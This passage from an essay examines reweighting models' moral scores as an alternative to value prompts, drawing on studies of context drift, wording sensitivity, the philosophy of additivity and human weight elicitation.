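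The gains didn't transfer well between models. When the team took the pattern of gains from one pair of models and adjusted only its overall strength for another pair, 40 of 42 combinations gave worse predictions than a single gain did. Gains also worked less well after the team reworded the prompts. An operator who has learned how strongly "religious" shifts one model's answers would therefore need to measure that shift again after switching models. The questions include social judgments, but the results don't separate moral judgments from the rest.

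### Stored weights and fresh scores

With reweighting, a conversation cannot change the weights or any scores the operator has already stored. But a new dilemma requires new scores, and if the model produces them during a long conversation, the earlier messages can influence them.

In the care-home case, a weight of 1.2 on autonomy and 1 on everything else gives a sum of −0.084, so the move counts as wrong. If the same model scores the case after a long conversation about accidents among the elderly, it might rate safety at +0.85 instead of +0.72. The sum then becomes +0.046 and the move counts as acceptable, even though the user did not change the weights.

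A model's moral answers can change during a conversation. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked four models about moral dilemmas and safety questions before and after ten rounds of debate with another model. GPT-5 changed its position 54.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 24.9% of the time. In a separate test on political questions, reading long texts on a topic changed 6.7% to 27.2% of answers, depending on the model. None of the models had a persona, so these were changes in their default outlook.

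Changing an answer after hearing a good argument can be reasonable, and ten rounds of deliberate debate is more pressure than most users apply. The study also measured whole answers, not scores for separate considerations. But scores do seem sensitive to surrounding text. When Kim and colleagues paraphrased the prompt asking how strongly a text supports a value, the rating moved by an average of 3.6 points on a scale from −10 to +10. Ranking texts against each other reduced the average shift to 2.3.

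The simplest protection is to score each case in a new conversation that contains only the case description. The description then has to include any relevant facts from the earlier discussion, and whoever summarizes them can slant them. Users of persona and value prompts can also open a new conversation or repeat the prompt before each dilemma, so reweighting has the largest advantage when a user sets a perspective once and never restates it.

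### How to measure both kinds of drift

A single experiment could compare drift in prompted verdicts with drift in scores. It would need a few hundred short moral cases on which the chosen perspective and the model's default initially disagree, since drift toward the default can't show up where they agree. The cases should be unrelated to the conversations. Otherwise, a score might change because the model had learned something relevant.

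The method of Luz de Araujo and colleagues is well suited to testing whether a prompted perspective lasts. The researcher would cut long conversations after 0, 10, 30 and 100 turns, add one case after each cut, and discard the answer before adding the next case. The user's messages would be identical in every condition, as in the study by Reani and colleagues. Some conversations would be about practical tasks, and others would include arguments against the chosen perspective.

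The test would have three conditions at each cut. In the first, the model would judge the case with the persona or value prompt at the start of the conversation. In the second, the default, it would judge the case with no prompt. In the third, also with no prompt, it would give only relevance and valence scores, and a program would combine them using weights fixed in advance. Suppose the prompted model approves of 70% of the acts at first and the default model approves of 40%. If the figures after 100 turns are 50% and 40%, the gap has shrunk from 30 points to 10, so the prompt has lost two-thirds of its effect on the approval rate. For reweighting, the researcher would count how many verdicts change when scores from turn 100 replace those from turn 0.

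Changes in opposite directions could cancel out in the overall approval rate, so the researcher should also count changed verdicts case by case in the prompted condition. Estimating the value weights at each cut would show which values had lost influence. Asking every question several times at turn 0 would show how many verdicts change by chance.

Two more conditions would test the remedies for persona drift. In one, the prompt is repeated just before each case, and in the other, the scores are produced in a new conversation. If repeating the prompt keeps verdicts as stable as scoring in a new conversation does, users can deal with drift by changing when they give the prompt, and drift is no longer much of a reason to prefer reweighting.

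## Tests of whether moral judgments behave like weighted sums

Reweighting assumes additivity, meaning that each consideration adds a fixed amount to the verdict whatever else is present. How much it matters if this assumption is false depends on how the sum is used. A researcher may want a formula that predicts the verdicts a model would reach by itself, while a user may want a rule for reaching verdicts, even if the model would reach different ones. The experiments below mostly test prediction. The philosophical objections apply to both uses, but they are stronger against some versions of the formula than others.

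### Kagan and the drowning cousin

Philosophers often test whether a factor matters by comparing two cases that differ in nothing else. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown, 2020) describes an example by James Rachels. One man drowns his innocent cousin. Another sets out to do the same, finds his cousin already drowning, and stands by while he dies. The two men seem equally bad, so Rachels concluded that killing is no worse in itself than letting die, and that active euthanasia is therefore no worse than passive euthanasia.

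The argument's premises are that the difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter in the drowning cases, and that a factor that makes no difference in one pair of cases makes none in any other. Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objected to the second premise. It holds if factors add up, because each then contributes the same amount in every case, but it can fail if a factor's effect depends on the rest of the case. For instance, both men in Rachels's example want their cousin dead, and that motive might cancel a difference between killing and letting die that would exist if the two were well-meaning doctors.

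Brown also discusses a view inspired by Kant, that happiness makes things better when the happy person is virtuous and worse when the person is vicious. With invented numbers, the value of each combination might be:

| | Happy | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | +10 | +4 |
| Vicious | −6 | −2 |

Happiness adds 6 in the top row and subtracts 4 in the bottom row, so no single number for happiness fits both.

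One reply is to add an interaction term, an amount that counts only when two considerations occur together. A vicious and unhappy person starts at −2, virtue adds 6, happiness subtracts 4, and the combination adds another 10, which reproduces all four numbers. But eight considerations form 28 pairs, and the 19 values on Schwartz's longer list form 171, so a user could set a few interaction weights by hand but not all.

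Brown replies that many supposed counterexamples to additivity count something twice, because the parts overlap. In Brown's sense, "virtuous" and "happy" overlap because both rule out a person who is vicious and unhappy. Kant's view becomes additive if we use parts that don't overlap and assign −8 to "not both virtuous and happy", −2 to "not both virtuous and unhappy", +8 to "not both vicious and happy", and +4 to "not both vicious and unhappy". The last three are true of a virtuous, happy person, and their weights sum to +10. The weights also give the right totals for the other combinations.

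This makes additivity seem to depend only on how we count the parts, and Brown thinks it does when the parts can't exist on their own. But this doesn't solve the problem for reweighting, because a user wants to set one weight on autonomy for every case, and nobody has a view about how much "not both virtuous and happy" should count.

### Dancy and the funny remark

Jonathan Dancy's objection goes further. He defends holism about reasons, the view that a consideration that favours an act in one case may count against an act in another, or not count at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates this with a funny remark. The humour is usually a reason to make the remark, but if the remark is also offensive, the humour may be no reason at all, rather than a reason that the offence outweighs. A receptive audience can enable the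 humour to count as a reason, and a gloomy mood can make it count for more.

From this, Dancy and other particularists argue that moral judgment doesn't depend on general principles. They reason that any consideration could count differently in another context, so a principle on which it always counts for an action, or always counts against it, will go wrong somewhere.

Reweighting can accept both steps, because the model scores valence separately for each case. Kaleido changed its score for consent when the description said that Marco didn't agree to the kiss. Holism would be a serious objection to a table that listed honesty as +1 and deception as −1 for all cases, but few people would build one. Holism is a problem for the weights, however, because a weight of 2 on humour doubles its influence in every case, and the user may have wanted it doubled at a party but unchanged at a funeral.

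Some philosophers reply that the real reason is the whole combination of facts, such as "an inoffensive joke for a receptive audience", and that this combination always counts the same way. Dancy rejects this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a worry that such large combinations would rarely recur. That would make them nearly useless for reweighting, since setting a weight on a consideration that comes up only once amounts to deciding that one case.

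A better reply for an operator is that the effects of context can follow rules. Kant arguably held that someone's happiness counts in favour of an act when the act is otherwise compatible with morality, and counts for nothing when it isn't. This view is holist, but it can be written as a simple rule. An operator could likewise set the humour term to zero whenever the remark is offensive.

Selim Berker also argued that particularists need reasons to combine in some regular way. If no finite rule takes us from the reasons in a case to a verdict, it is hard to say what "counting in favour" means. His argument supports having some formula for combining reasons, though not necessarily addition.

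### Judging people by two acts

The philosophical cases show that judgments can depart from a sum, but not how often or how far. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures this in ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The researchers began with 229 one-sentence acts, such as giving a homeless person a spare sandwich. Each model compared two people, each described by one act, and chose the morally better one. From about 1,700 choices per model, the researchers calculated an Elo rating for each act, using the system that ranks chess players. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of being chosen. They then combined 20 of the acts into 160 two-act descriptions of people and had each model make 1,200 choices between those. If a model judges people by adding up the values of their acts, a person's rating should follow from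 the sum of the two acts' ratings.

Addition mostly held. The summed ratings explained 73% of the variance in the ratings of people, ranging from 56% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 80% for Qwen3.5-Flash. Some of the remaining variance is noise, because each two-act person appeared in only 15 comparisons. But the errors were correlated across models (0.565 on average), so part of the departure from addition seems systematic. Some of that correlation could also have arisen because the models judged the same pairs in the same order.

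The clearest departure from a weighted sum involved extreme acts. Zhang and colleagues compared people with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong against people with two minor virtues. Averaged over the ten models, the summed act ratings were almost identical (2,119.0 and 2,120.1), but the people with the extreme virtue were rated 35 points higher. All ten models rated them higher. The gap remained when the team allowed a curved relation between sums and ratings, and when it used human labels for "extreme" and "minor" instead of a model's.

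Thirty-five points is a small lead. Under the Elo formula, it means winning about 55% of the time instead of 50%. It matters when the totals are close. Suppose a model gives these ratings:

| Person | First act | Second act | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pulls a stranger and a baby from a burning car (1,290) | Drinks with a colleague during work hours (820) | 2,110 |
| B | Gives away a spare sandwich (1,070) | Enforces a rule (1,060) | 2,130 |

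The sum puts B ahead by 20. In the study, each point in the summed act ratings was worth about 0.86 points in the rating of a person, so B's advantage shrinks to 17. The extra 35 points for the extreme virtue then put A ahead by 18, so the sum predicts the wrong choice.

The same thing could happen with reasons inside a single case. Suppose a woman misses her sister's wedding, which she had promised to attend, to sit with a dying friend. The friend's need contributes +0.80, the promise −0.35, family loyalty −0.30 and her parents' disappointment −0.20. The total is −0.05, so she was wrong according to the formula. If the model weighs its strongest reason 10% more heavily than the score implies, the friend's need contributes +0.88 and the total is +0.03. The flip point for the friend's need is then 1.06 for the formula but 0.97 for the model. If a user left that weight at 1, the formula and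 the model would give different verdicts.

This is an extrapolation, since Zhang and colleagues tested how models combine acts when judging a person, not how they combine reasons when judging an act. Descriptions that all contain two acts also cannot show whether the models add or average. Telling these apart would require descriptions of people with different numbers of acts, because adding a small good deed to a heroic one raises a sum but lowers an average.

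### Rankings that appear only after averaging

Researchers can test one consequence of additivity without knowing any of the scores. If a model decides which of two wrongs is worse by comparing totals, its choices must be transitive. If it judges A worse than B and B worse than C, it must judge A worse than C. A model that instead judges C worse than A can't be comparing totals, because no three numbers can be ordered that way.

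Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested this with violations of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each of the 21 possible pairs, five models chose which violation was morally worse. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and a fast version of Grok 4.1. The team repeated the comparisons at six levels of severity and with the two violations in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all. The models answered without reasoning first, because the team read each choice from the probabilities the model gave to "1" and "2" as its first word.

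| Standard | Requirement | Sets that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | One ranking, which each pair follows with a probability of at least 50% | 36 of 60 |
| Strict | One ranking, which each pair follows with a probability of at least 90% | 8 of 60 |
| Mixture | Choices that could come from drawing among several rankings | 13 of 60 |

Wasson and colleagues describe this as partial and unstable structure, but it is far more than chance would produce. If coin tosses decided all 21 pairs, only about one set in 400 would meet the weak standard, because a single circle is enough to fail it. GPT-5.2 met it in 10 of its 12 sets. Some of this order may reflect the severity of the violations rather than principle, since human raters had judged the physical-care violations worse than the loyalty violations at every level.

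The effect of presentation order is harder to excuse. In 26 of 30 comparisons, swapping which violation came first changed the model's ranking or the cycles in its judgments. Some of these changes were trivial, such as two nearly tied principles trading places, but others were large. In one of Grok's sets, violating physical care went from being ranked worst to second least bad.

The team then averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets, as many studies do. Four of the five models now had a single clear ranking, with physical care first and loyalty last, much like most people in an earlier study. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, this average ranking didn't match the ranking in any individual set.

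A small invented example shows how averaging can do this. Each cell gives the probability that the model calls the first violation worse.

| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| Set 2 | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 55% |

In set 1, A is worse than B, B is worse than C, and C is worse than A. Set 2 reverses all three comparisons. Neither set can be ranked, but their average ranks A as worst, then B, then C.

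Fitting a single set of weights to a model's verdicts, as the medical studies did with their cost ratios, does not show that the model uses weights, because a fitting program returns its best weights either way. A formula with fixed weights can produce different rankings at different levels of severity, because a mild betrayal and a serious one get different scores. A large effect of the order of two options, however, means that something outside the formula is influencing the choice, because swapping them changes neither the scores nor the weights. A researcher should therefore fit the weights separately for each order, compare them, and check that they predict cases left out of the fitting.

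The finding is less of a problem when the user sets the weights, because reweighting uses only the model's scores and doesn't require the model to have stable priorities of its own.

### What models say matters most

In their study of drugs, policies and software, discussed earlier, Freedman and Toni compared asking a model for its priorities with inferring them from its choices. Each choice was between two options with four attributes, such as a drug's efficacy and safety, each rated low, medium or high. The researchers fitted a weighted sum of the differences between the options' attributes to each model's choices. It predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems, compared with 69.2% for a sum with equal weights.

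They also fitted a version that didn't assume additivity, with a separate prediction for each combination of differences. It did almost exactly as well, at 80.6%. This is the best evidence here that a sum can describe a model's choices, though the test was fairly weak. There were only 400 training problems for more than 400 possible combinations, so the non-additive version used an additive estimate where it had little data. The test also used tables of separate attributes, which suit a sum better than stories about families do.

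When the models named the attribute that had mattered most, they agreed with the fitted weights 61% of the time. Many of the mismatches occurred where the top two attributes contributed about equally. The two answers differed in 42% of those cases, compared with 11% of cases where one attribute clearly led. To test which answer was more accurate, Freedman and Toni removed one attribute from the description in 314 mismatches. Removing the attribute that the fitted weights ranked first changed the choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the attribute that the model had named. As with the medical cost ratios, an operator learns more from a model's choices than from its explanations of them.

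The study also found that when two options were identical on an attribute, some models still gave that attribute a positive score about 88% of the time. The models had been asked how decisive each difference was, so the correct score was zero. Their scores seem to have mixed an attribute's general importance with its relevance to the case. If a model does this with moral considerations, its relevance scores already contain some of its own priorities. A user who then doubles the weight on autonomy doubles a score that the model's own weighting of autonomy has already raised or lowered.

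### How wording moves a verdict

A formula can't predict a verdict well if the verdict changes when nothing important in the dilemma does. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 dilemmas from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and had a model rewrite each one in 11 ways. Four older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then judged whether the writer, the other party, both or neither was at fault.

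| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (repeated runs) | 4% to 13%, depending on the model |
| A trivial detail added, altered or removed | 7.5% |
| A remark that puts the writer in a better or worse light | 10.8% |
| The same story from another point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict instead of after | 22.8% |
| Instructions in a different part of the prompt | 22.5% |

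Changing trivial details in the story affected the model's judgments no more than rerunning the model did. Changing the point of view had a much larger effect, as did changing the instructions while keeping the story the same.

One writer had questioned his girlfriend's choice of caffeinated tea because caffeine gave her severe anxiety. Three of the four models said nobody was at fault. When the story ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of a question, three models blamed him. Claude 3.7 Sonnet now called him paternalistic, although the facts were the same.

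A model can move from "neither" to "the other party" without changing its judgment of the writer, and 42% of the changes caused by rewriting were of this kind. Verdicts that nobody was at fault changed 54% of the time, compared with 9% for verdicts against the other party. Much of the instability is therefore in cases where reasonable people might also hesitate. Four reasoning models from the same period still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the format of the request changed.

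Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked newer models 1.35 million questions about 20 well-known dilemmas. A model that approves of an act should say yes to "do you approve?" and no to "do you oppose?". Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to say no to both. Its bias toward "no" was 0.91 on a scale where 1 is the largest possible bias. Huang also varied which answer came first, and traced 0.70 of this bias to the word itself and 0.21 to its position in the answer order.

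Asking both questions and comparing the answers doesn't catch every problem. GPT-5.6 Luna, without reasoning, passed that check with a bias of only 0.08. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, the model favoured whichever label affirmed the question, with a strength of 0.42. Reasoning greatly reduced some biases and left others in place. In Claude Opus 5 at its highest reasoning setting, all of these biases were small.

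The biases were largest where a model's judgment was almost evenly balanced and nearly vanished where it strongly favored one answer. A change of weight is also most likely to matter in close cases. If a researcher asks a single yes-or-no question before and after a value prompt, the wording of the question could affect the answer as much as the prompt does.

### Are separate scores any steadier?

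Reweighting avoids asking for a verdict, but it helps only if scores for single considerations are less sensitive to wording than verdicts are. No study seems to have tested this on moral cases, though two come close.

Huang also had the models rate how acceptable each course of action was, using different scales and phrasings. On a scale from −1 to +1, the typical spread between equivalent phrasings was 0.10 to 0.21. That is much smaller than the worst yes-or-no biases, though not much smaller than the milder ones. But these ratings were of whole acts. A rating of one consideration, such as how far autonomy counts against moving the father, could be steadier because the question is narrower, or less steady because people rarely ask it and models have seen fewer examples.

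Freedman and Toni had models score single attributes. They presented each problem four ways and sampled each version three times. Pairs of the twelve resulting choices agreed 84% of the time when the choices came from summed scores, and 73% of the time when the model chose directly. This supports scoring, but the model could read the levels of the attributes, such as a drug's durability, from a table. In a moral case it has to work out the levels from a story, and the value ratings that Kim and colleagues collected for texts were sensitive to wording.

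Errors in the scores also carry over into the total. Suppose rewording shifts each of the four products in the care-home case at random, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The error in the total then has a standard deviation of 0.2. With equal weights the total is +0.06, so about 38% of rewordings would reverse the verdict. Doubling the weight on autonomy also doubles the error on autonomy, but it moves the total to −0.66, so fewer than 1% of rewordings would reverse the verdict. An operator could reduce random errors by scoring the case in several wordings and averaging, but that wouldn't reduce a consistent bias, such as a more sympathetic view of whoever tells the story.

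A simple, direct test would have a current model give both a verdict and a full set of scores for every version of the dilemmas that van Nuenen and Sachdeva rewrote. The researcher would fix the weights in advance, then compare how often the formula's verdict and the model's own verdict changed between versions. The two methods should start out about equally decisive, because a formula that put every case far from zero would look stable even if its scores were poor.

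Letting models state their decisions in their own words may also be an easier way to get a stable verdict. Huang did this and had a second model record which course of action they had chosen. The recorded choices typically had a correlation of 0.87 with the acceptability ratings. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tried free answers, and more than half of the verdicts changed. The results probably differ because Huang's models had two courses of action to decide between, while van Nuenen and Sachdeva's received only the Reddit post, with no instruction to give a verdict, and often replied with sympathy and practical advice.

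### Predicting a verdict and choosing a rule

A weighted sum gives a useful but rough prediction of a model's moral judgments. It captures most of the pattern in simple choices, but it misses some of the influence of extreme acts and can't account for the effects of order and wording. These failures are a problem for researchers who want to infer a model's values from its verdicts.

Objections to weighted sums matter much less if a user wants a rule to follow. Nobody would want a formula to reproduce a model's habit of saying no, so a sum that departs from the model's verdict for that reason is an improvement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes principles that explain why acts are right or wrong from principles that guide decisions, and illustrates the difference with investment advice. "Buy low and sell high" explains what success is, but "have a diversified portfolio"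 is more helpful to an investor. Kagan's and Dancy's arguments are strongest against a weighted sum as an explanation. A sum could still be a good guide if it gave acceptable verdicts in most cases and people could see how it reached them.

Dancy would answer that we can do without such guides. A review of his book *Ethics without Principles* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews contrasts Gerry, who is predictable because he follows principles, with Patty, who is predictable because she reliably judges the reasons in each case. If Patty is reliable, a formula adds little and will sometimes be cruder than her judgment. The argument for imposing a formula on a language model is that many models don't yet judge as reliably as Patty, at least when they answer without reasoning. That argument weakens as models improve, and Opus 5's results suggest that some already have.

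The user still has to decide which rule to impose. Zhang and colleagues gave 25 people five of the comparisons between an extreme virtue paired with a minor wrong and two minor virtues. All ten models favoured the extreme virtue every time, but people did so in 62% of their choices, which can't be distinguished from an even split with so few participants. Neither a plain sum nor a formula with a bonus for extreme acts would represent everyone, because some people think that heroism makes up for a lot and others don't. An operator could offer the bonus as a separate setting and leave it at zero unless it is needed to match the user's own judgments.

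## Human evidence on where the weights come from

A reweighting formula applies any weight exactly, including one that misstates what the user cares about. An operator can get weights by asking people to rate the importance of each value, by asking how much of one value they would give up for another, or by estimating the weights from their choices. These methods can produce very different weights for the same person.

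### Two answers from one user

Suppose a user is setting weights for cases like the daughter's decision to move her father. The user rates the importance of autonomy as 9 out of 10 and the importance of safety as 6, so autonomy gets 1.5 times the weight of safety.

The operator then explains the scales. A full point of safety is the difference between a serious fall every month and no falls. A full point of autonomy is the difference between choosing where to live and having no say in it. The operator asks the user how much of that gain in safety would just make up for losing the full point of autonomy, and she says 80%. A full point of autonomy is therefore worth 0.8 points of safety to her, so autonomy gets 0.8 times the weight of safety.

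In the care-home case, the rating gives a total of −0.30, so the move is wrong. The trade-off answer gives +0.20, so the move is acceptable.

The user's importance ratings and trade-off answer may be consistent, because when she rated importance she may have been thinking of autonomy as freedom over a whole life and of safety as wearing a seat belt. The formula should use the trade-off answer, since a weight is an exchange rate between scales. Swing weighting is an easier way to ask about that trade-off. If she values a full-point change in safety at 100 and a full-point change in autonomy at 80, the weight of autonomy relative to safety is again 0.8.

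### Ratings that ignore the range

If the options differ less on some value, its weight should shrink in proportion. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) reports that people adjust their weights too little. The bias was smaller when the researchers estimated weights by regression than when people stated ratios directly.

*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) compares how much people adjust their weights to attribute ranges, using an index that is 0 for no adjustment and 1 for full adjustment. Von Nitzsch and Weber's participants averaged 0.34. In the experiments behind *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, direct ratings scored 0.12, swing weighting 0.62, and trade-off questions 0.63 to 0.78. Trade-off questions are therefore better than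 direct ratings but still imperfect.

Monat illustrates the error with a car buyer who puts 70% of the weight on price and 10% each on fuel economy, performance and style. The three cars on the shortlist cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100, and each attribute is scored on a scale from the worst of the three to the best. The cheapest car beats the most expensive by 7.0 to 3.0, although it saves only $200 and is worse on everything else. Fully adjusting for the narrow price range would cut the weight on price to 17.9%, and the most expensive car would win easily. With the partial adjustment typical of swing weighting, price still has 50.7% of the weight and the cheapest car wins by 5.07 to 4.94. Monat built the example to show the problem, and says that the error makes no difference in many decisions.

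His remedy is to fix the ends of each scale at the best and worst the person can realistically imagine, and then use ordinary importance ratings. Reweighting is already close to this if a score of 1 on autonomy means the same thing in every case. But users can't rate importance sensibly unless they know what a 1 stands for, so an operator should show them a few cases that score near 1 on each value. The questionnaires behind Schwartz profiles don't provide such anchors either.

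### How well people know their own weights

Trade-off questions also assume that people know what they would give up. Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein's 1971 review of research on judgment is a standard source for the view that people have limited insight into their own weights. More recent evidence suggests they have more insight than this view implies.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked three groups of about 240 Americans to choose between homes to rent or films to watch. Each participant made 100 choices between options with nine attributes, such as size and kitchen quality for homes. Participants then rated how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these ratings with the weights that best explained their choices. The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies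 of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes.

Many people in the home studies had used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding these people lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82. Strangers who saw the same choices, and earned more money for accurate guesses, reached correlations of only about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, so people knew something that their choices didn't reveal to others. By contrast, language models' self-reported cost ratios were a poor guide to their diagnoses.

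These results probably overstate how well a user could set moral weights in advance. Participants knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose, and they gave their weights after making 100 choices, while someone opening a settings page wouldn't have made any. A moral value like loyalty is also harder to picture than a kitchen. Only 40% of participants seem to have used a full weighted sum. The rest took shortcuts, so even an accurate report of their weights wouldn't fully describe how they decided.

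### When equal weights are good enough

Errors in measuring the weights would matter little if slightly wrong weights gave nearly the same verdicts. Dawes found something similar for predictions in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). The table shows how closely several methods' predictions correlated with actual outcomes.

| Outcome | People's own predictions | Weights fitted to those predictions | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes, tested on new cases |
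|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat people's own predictions in all three rows and beat weights fitted to outcomes in two. Fitted weights are unstable in small samples. Dawes says they need 15 or 20 observations per predictor before they do better than equal weights on new cases. By that standard, an operator would need a user to judge 120 to 160 cases before fitting weights for eight considerations.

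Equal weights do well partly because different weights often give similar totals. Dawes notes that X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80 when X and Y are uncorrelated. More generally, if X and Y have equal variances and a correlation of r, the two totals have a correlation of (4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r).

A moral verdict depends on whether the total is above zero, so the correlation between the totals from two sets of weights can be converted into the share of verdicts that differ between them. If the contributions of autonomy and safety both follow bell curves centred on zero, that share is the angle whose cosine is the correlation, divided by 180 degrees.

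| Correlation between the two contributions | Verdicts changed by doubling one weight | Verdicts changed by going from 1:2 to 2:1 |
|---|---|---|
| +0.8 | 4% | 7% |
| 0 | 10% | 20% |
| −0.5 | 17% | 33% |
| −0.8 | 25% | 50% |

Reweighting changes few verdicts when values usually agree, so a user can set the weights roughly. The same change of weights can reverse up to half of the verdicts when one value usually favours an act that the other opposes. Dawes restricts his claim to predictors that aren't negatively correlated. People mostly ask for advice about dilemmas, where the values conflict, so his result gives little assurance that rough weights will work for them. It also assumes that every consideration has the right sign, so it doesn't cover errors in valence.

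Dawes also describes a public dispute that equal weights helped to settle. In the 1970s, Denver's police wanted a new type of bullet, and opponents said it would cause worse injuries. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, had ballistics experts score bullets on three criteria drawn from policymakers' answers about what a bullet should achieve: stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and avoiding harm to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers used equal ones. The highest-scoring bullet stopped attackers better than the old one and was less likely to injure people, and all sides accepted it. However, the two safety criteria were almost perfectly correlated, so "equal" weights gave safety about two-thirds of the total weight.

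### Weights estimated from physicians' choices

Moral verdicts can't be checked against a later grade or diagnosis, but researchers can still estimate the weights behind them. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* with 50 medical dilemmas, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient against the patient's will. Each dilemma had two options, labeled by whether they promote, violate or don't affect each of four values: autonomy, beneficence (acting in the patient's best interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice.

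Twenty-five US physicians judged each case once, and 12 models judged it ten times in the role of an experienced physician. The team fitted the choices with a weighted sum of the differences between the options' labels, then converted the weights into percentages that add up to 100.

| Decision-maker | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians, pooled | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
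| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% |

The share that individual physicians gave autonomy ranged from 16.7% to 81.3%. Eight of the models fell within the physicians' range. The other four, including GPT-5.2, gave autonomy no more than 12.8%. A patient who cares a lot about autonomy might therefore need to change the weights much more with one model than with another.

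Some of the differences between physicians are probably noise. Fifty choices is below Dawes's guideline for estimating four weights, and the team couldn't rule out equal weights for 14 of the 25 physicians. Applying a different statistical method to the same choices raised the physicians' overall share for autonomy from 43.7% to 55.8%.

The estimates also depend on the labels. Chandak and colleagues randomly changed some "promotes" and "violates" labels to "neutral" and refitted the models' weights. The shares moved by 2.3 percentage points on average when they changed 5% of these labels, and by 7.5 points when they changed 30%.

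Those averages make the weights look steadier than they are. When eight physicians relabelled the cases, pairs of them agreed on only 59% of labels. The team adopted a new label only if most of the raters preferred it, which changed 38 of the 400 labels. Those 38 changes altered the top value for six of the 12 models and the full ranking of values for ten. Most disagreements were about whether a value was involved at all, which is also what relevance scores measure.

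An operator who estimates a user's weights from the user's choices has the same problem. But if the scoring model always understates a value by the same proportion, the fitted weight will be larger to compensate, and the fitted weights will then suit only that scoring model.

### Kidneys and coin flips

Choices can also show that a person has no settled preference. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared people's choices with those of nine older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each case had one kidney and two patients who differed in features such as age, drinking and number of dependents.

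Models mostly agreed with people when the patients differed only in age or drinking, but often disagreed about which feature mattered more. People generally put age ahead of drinking, but might still favour an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had a history of cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. In a weighted sum, this happens when one feature's weight is too large for the others combined to outweigh. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku changed their priorities, putting drinking first when they could see their earlier answers and age first when they couldn't.

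The models' answers also varied much less than people's. Across 14 cases, 17.3% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% of each model's answers. When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, people used it in every kind of case, while the models rarely used it.

Training on people's decisions helped only partly. It raised the accuracy of Qwen 3 14B from 45% to 66% on cases with the coin option, about the same as that of a small conventional neural network trained on the same data. The trained models started flipping coins, but more than 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

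A weighted sum that has to return "acceptable" or "wrong" hides indecision. The care-home total of +0.06 comes from 0.90 in favour of the move and 0.84 against it. A trivial case with 0.08 in favour and 0.02 against has the same total, though someone might find the care-home decision much harder. An operator could show both sides of the sum and report "too close to call" when the total is within some margin of zero. Cases on which the user was undecided could be used to set that margin.

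### Numbers or words

None of these experiments asked people to state a change in their values or compared numbers with words for doing so. Morris and colleagues provide some support for numbers, but their participants described choices they had already made. Words are probably easier to use for saying which value should count for more and which should count for less. A number also gives the size of the change, but its accuracy depends on how well the user understands the scale. The user in the care-home example could honestly have typed either 1.5 or 0.8.

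A study could have users describe the same intended change both as numeric weights and as a prompt, then judge a set of new cases as they would want the steered model to judge them. The better method is the one that makes the model match more of those judgments. Comparing the two descriptions wouldn't be enough because, as Tversky notes, logically equivalent ways of asking for a preference produce systematically different answers.

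Users may not need to state a number. A user could say "prioritize autonomy", and the operator could work out her weight from her verdicts on a few cases, as long as the scores for those cases are sound. For example, the flip point for autonomy is 1.08 in the care-home case and 3 in the case of the host who takes a drunk guest's keys. If she thinks the daughter was wrong and the host was right, and the other weights are 1, her weight on autonomy must be between 1.08 and 3. A third case with a flip point of 2 would cut that range roughly in half.
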